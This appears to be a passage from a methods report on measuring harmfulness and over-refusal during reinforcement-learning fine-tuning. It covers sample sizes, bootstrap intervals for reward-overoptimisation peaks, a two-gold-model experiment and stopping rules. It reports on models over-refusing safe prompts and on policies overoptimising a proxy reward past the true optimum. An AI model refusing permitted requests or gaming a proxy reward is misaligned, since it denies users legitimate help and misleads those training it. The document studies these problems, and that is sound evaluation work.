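Language-model judges sometimes decline to answer. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. Dropping those cases could bias a harmfulness rate, because the judge may decline the worst responses most often. If a judge labels 20 of 1,000 responses harmful and declines another 50, the true count could be from 20 to 70, even if every verdict it gave was correct.

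HarmBench, a set of 400 requests, is a common choice for harmful prompts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models on it and found that a single underlying tendency to refuse did not explain them well. Separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted the results better. A quarter of the prompts concern copyright, so a model that starts reciting song lyrics can appear to have become dangerous. A team using HarmBench should report those prompts separately or leave them out.

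In the same study, the models passed 92–94% of the items on average in three other sets, including SimpleSafetyTests. These sets can still show harmlessness falling, but a policy that starts near the maximum has little room to improve first, so a peak would be hard to see. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses *SORRY-Bench*, which covers 44 narrower categories of risk.

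The prompt sets for over-refusal have different faults. *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 volunteers to judge a tenth of the prompts in several sets. The volunteers considered about half of the supposedly safe OR-Bench prompts harmful, including one about expressing controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection". Refusing such a prompt may be reasonable. The safe XSTest prompts were less disputed, but three of the five models tested refused none of them. Since the sample had only about 25 such prompts, a true refusal rate of up to about 11% could still have produced that result.

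Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 1,855 prompts that ten models refused 64% of the time on average. They chose prompts that tend to trigger refusals, so the set is better for tracking changes between checkpoints than for estimating how often users encounter refusals.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the number of prompts needed at each checkpoint is approximately

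$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0295}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Larger changes need far fewer prompts.

| Change in rate | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 |

The 250 safe prompts in XSTest are therefore enough to detect a doubling of over-refusal from 10%, but not from 5%. According to *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), StrongREJECT contains 313 harmful requests, AdvBench 520 and HEx-PHI 300. Together, these three common sets have 1,133, about half of what the team needs.

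Sampling several responses per prompt helps, but responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. If their correlation is ρ, k responses to each of m prompts are equivalent to mk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent responses. Four responses to each of the 1,133 prompts are equivalent to about 2,390 independent responses if ρ is 0.3, which is just enough, but only about 1,810 if ρ is 0.5.

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint also reduces the number needed. In the best case, every prompt that drew a harmful answer at the first checkpoint also draws one at the second, and about 780 prompts are enough. These figures are for one planned comparison. A team that compares 20 checkpoints with the initial policy and wants to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5% needs about 4,400 prompts, before any reduction from reusing them.

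### How certain is the location of a peak?

The team can use a bootstrap to estimate an interval for each peak. It draws a new set of prompts at random from the old one, with replacement, and keeps each prompt's scores from all checkpoints together. It then fits a smooth curve to the new averages, records where the curve peaks, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded positions form the interval. To find out which peak comes first, the team should also record the gap between the quality and harmlessness peaks each time, because the gap can be clearly different from zero even when the two intervals overlap. If the highest point is at the last checkpoint, the run ended too soon to show a peak.

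The interval will often be wide. Under Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, gold reward is only about 2% below its maximum when d is 20% away from the peak. If the team can't detect differences smaller than that, it can only narrow a peak at 20 nats to between 13 and 29 nats.

The bootstrap covers uncertainty about prompts but not differences between training runs. When Amini and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning five times with the log-ratio estimator in the penalty, both the final reward and KL distance varied considerably. The team therefore needs several random seeds, for the reward model as well as the policy. If each peak were equally likely to come first, five runs would all give the same order by chance 6% of the time and six runs 3% of the time, so the team needs at least six runs to pass the usual 5% test on order alone.

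### An experiment with two gold models

One run can show the order of the peaks under one reward. To find out what determines that order, the team needs to control the reward, which it can do by extending Gao and colleagues' synthetic design. One gold model scores quality and labels comparisons of responses to ordinary prompts. Another scores harmlessness and labels comparisons of responses to harmful and borderline prompts. The team trains a single proxy on all the labels, optimises a policy against it, and scores every checkpoint with both gold models.

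The harmlessness model must score a useful answer above a refusal when a borderline prompt is safe. Otherwise, its score will rise as over-refusal gets worse. A good benchmark score doesn't rule out this problem, because the benchmark's labels can be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mislabelled items in the safety part of RM-Bench, a test for reward models. One prompt asks why brown rice can't speak correct English. The response marked as better invents a slang meaning for the phrase, and the one marked as worse points out that the question seems nonsensical. The team should check by hand how the model scores responses to borderline prompts.

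The experiment should vary the mix of labels, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. If the total number of comparisons stays fixed, adding harmlessness labels removes quality labels, and either change could move the peaks. Setting the two numbers separately is better, for example 30,000 of each, then 30,000 quality and 3,000 harmlessness labels, then the reverse. If the rule that Aouad and colleagues give for KL budgets applies to each kind of label separately, the kind with 3,000 comparisons should peak about 2.3 nats earlier than the kind with 30,000. This is only a rough guess, because their theory doesn't predict a fall past the peak, but the experiment could test it.

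Most of this needs no policy training, because the team can reuse one pool of stored responses for every proxy, as Aouad and colleagues did. From a pool of S responses, it can calculate the average result of best-of-n over every possible choice of n. With the responses ranked by proxy reward from lowest (1) to highest (S), the response at rank i wins with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{S}{n}$$

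because the other n − 1 responses must all rank below it. With four responses and n = 2, the probabilities from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This gives much smoother curves than drawing n responses once. Three mixes, three proxy sizes and three amounts of data, with six seeds each, would require 162 small reward models but only one pool of responses.

A pool can miss rare behaviour. If the initial policy gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, 44% of pools of 8,192 responses will contain no harmful answers. The team should therefore repeat the most informative settings with reinforcement learning. Three mixes with six seeds each would take 18 runs. A useful control would be to replace the harmlessness model with a second quality model, to show how far apart two peaks can be for reasons unrelated to harmlessness.

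### When should training stop?

A team that has both curves can stop at the peak of a combined score, at whichever peak comes first, or at the best quality that keeps harmful output below a fixed limit. The earlier example with two curves shows how these rules differ if we also assume that the share of harmful answers starts at 4% and falls by 1.5 percentage points for each point gained in harmlessness.

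| Stopping rule | KL distance (nats) | Share of maximum quality gain | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First peak | 5.8 | 87% | 1.1% |
| Peak of the equal-weight average | 8.7 | 93% | 1.2% |
| At most 1.5% harmful answers | 14 | 99% | 1.5% |
| Quality peak, for comparison | 20 | 100% | 2.0% |

Stopping at the first peak gives up 6 points of quality gain compared with stopping at the combined peak, and it reduces harm so little that confirming the reduction would take well over 100,000 prompts per checkpoint. This rule also fails if the initial policy is already at its safest, because the first peak is then at zero KL distance and no training is allowed. Stopping at the combined peak avoids this problem, but a small weight on harmlessness can hide a serious decline in it.

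A fixed limit makes the acceptable amount of harm explicit, so it seems the best of the three for a developer who can defend a particular number. Over-refusal needs a separate limit. The harm limit needs a margin for sampling error. With 2,300 prompts and a limit of 1.5%, a model that gives 23 harmful answers passes, because the upper end of the one-sided 95% interval is 1.3%. A model that gives 30 fails, because the upper end is 1.7%, although the observed rate is 1.3%.

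All three rules require training past the stopping point and then going back to an earlier checkpoint. A peak is visible only after the scores have fallen, and harmful output can exceed a limit and later drop below it again. The team should choose the checkpoint with one set of prompts and report its scores on another. Otherwise it will tend to pick a checkpoint that scored well partly by luck, and the reported scores will be too good.
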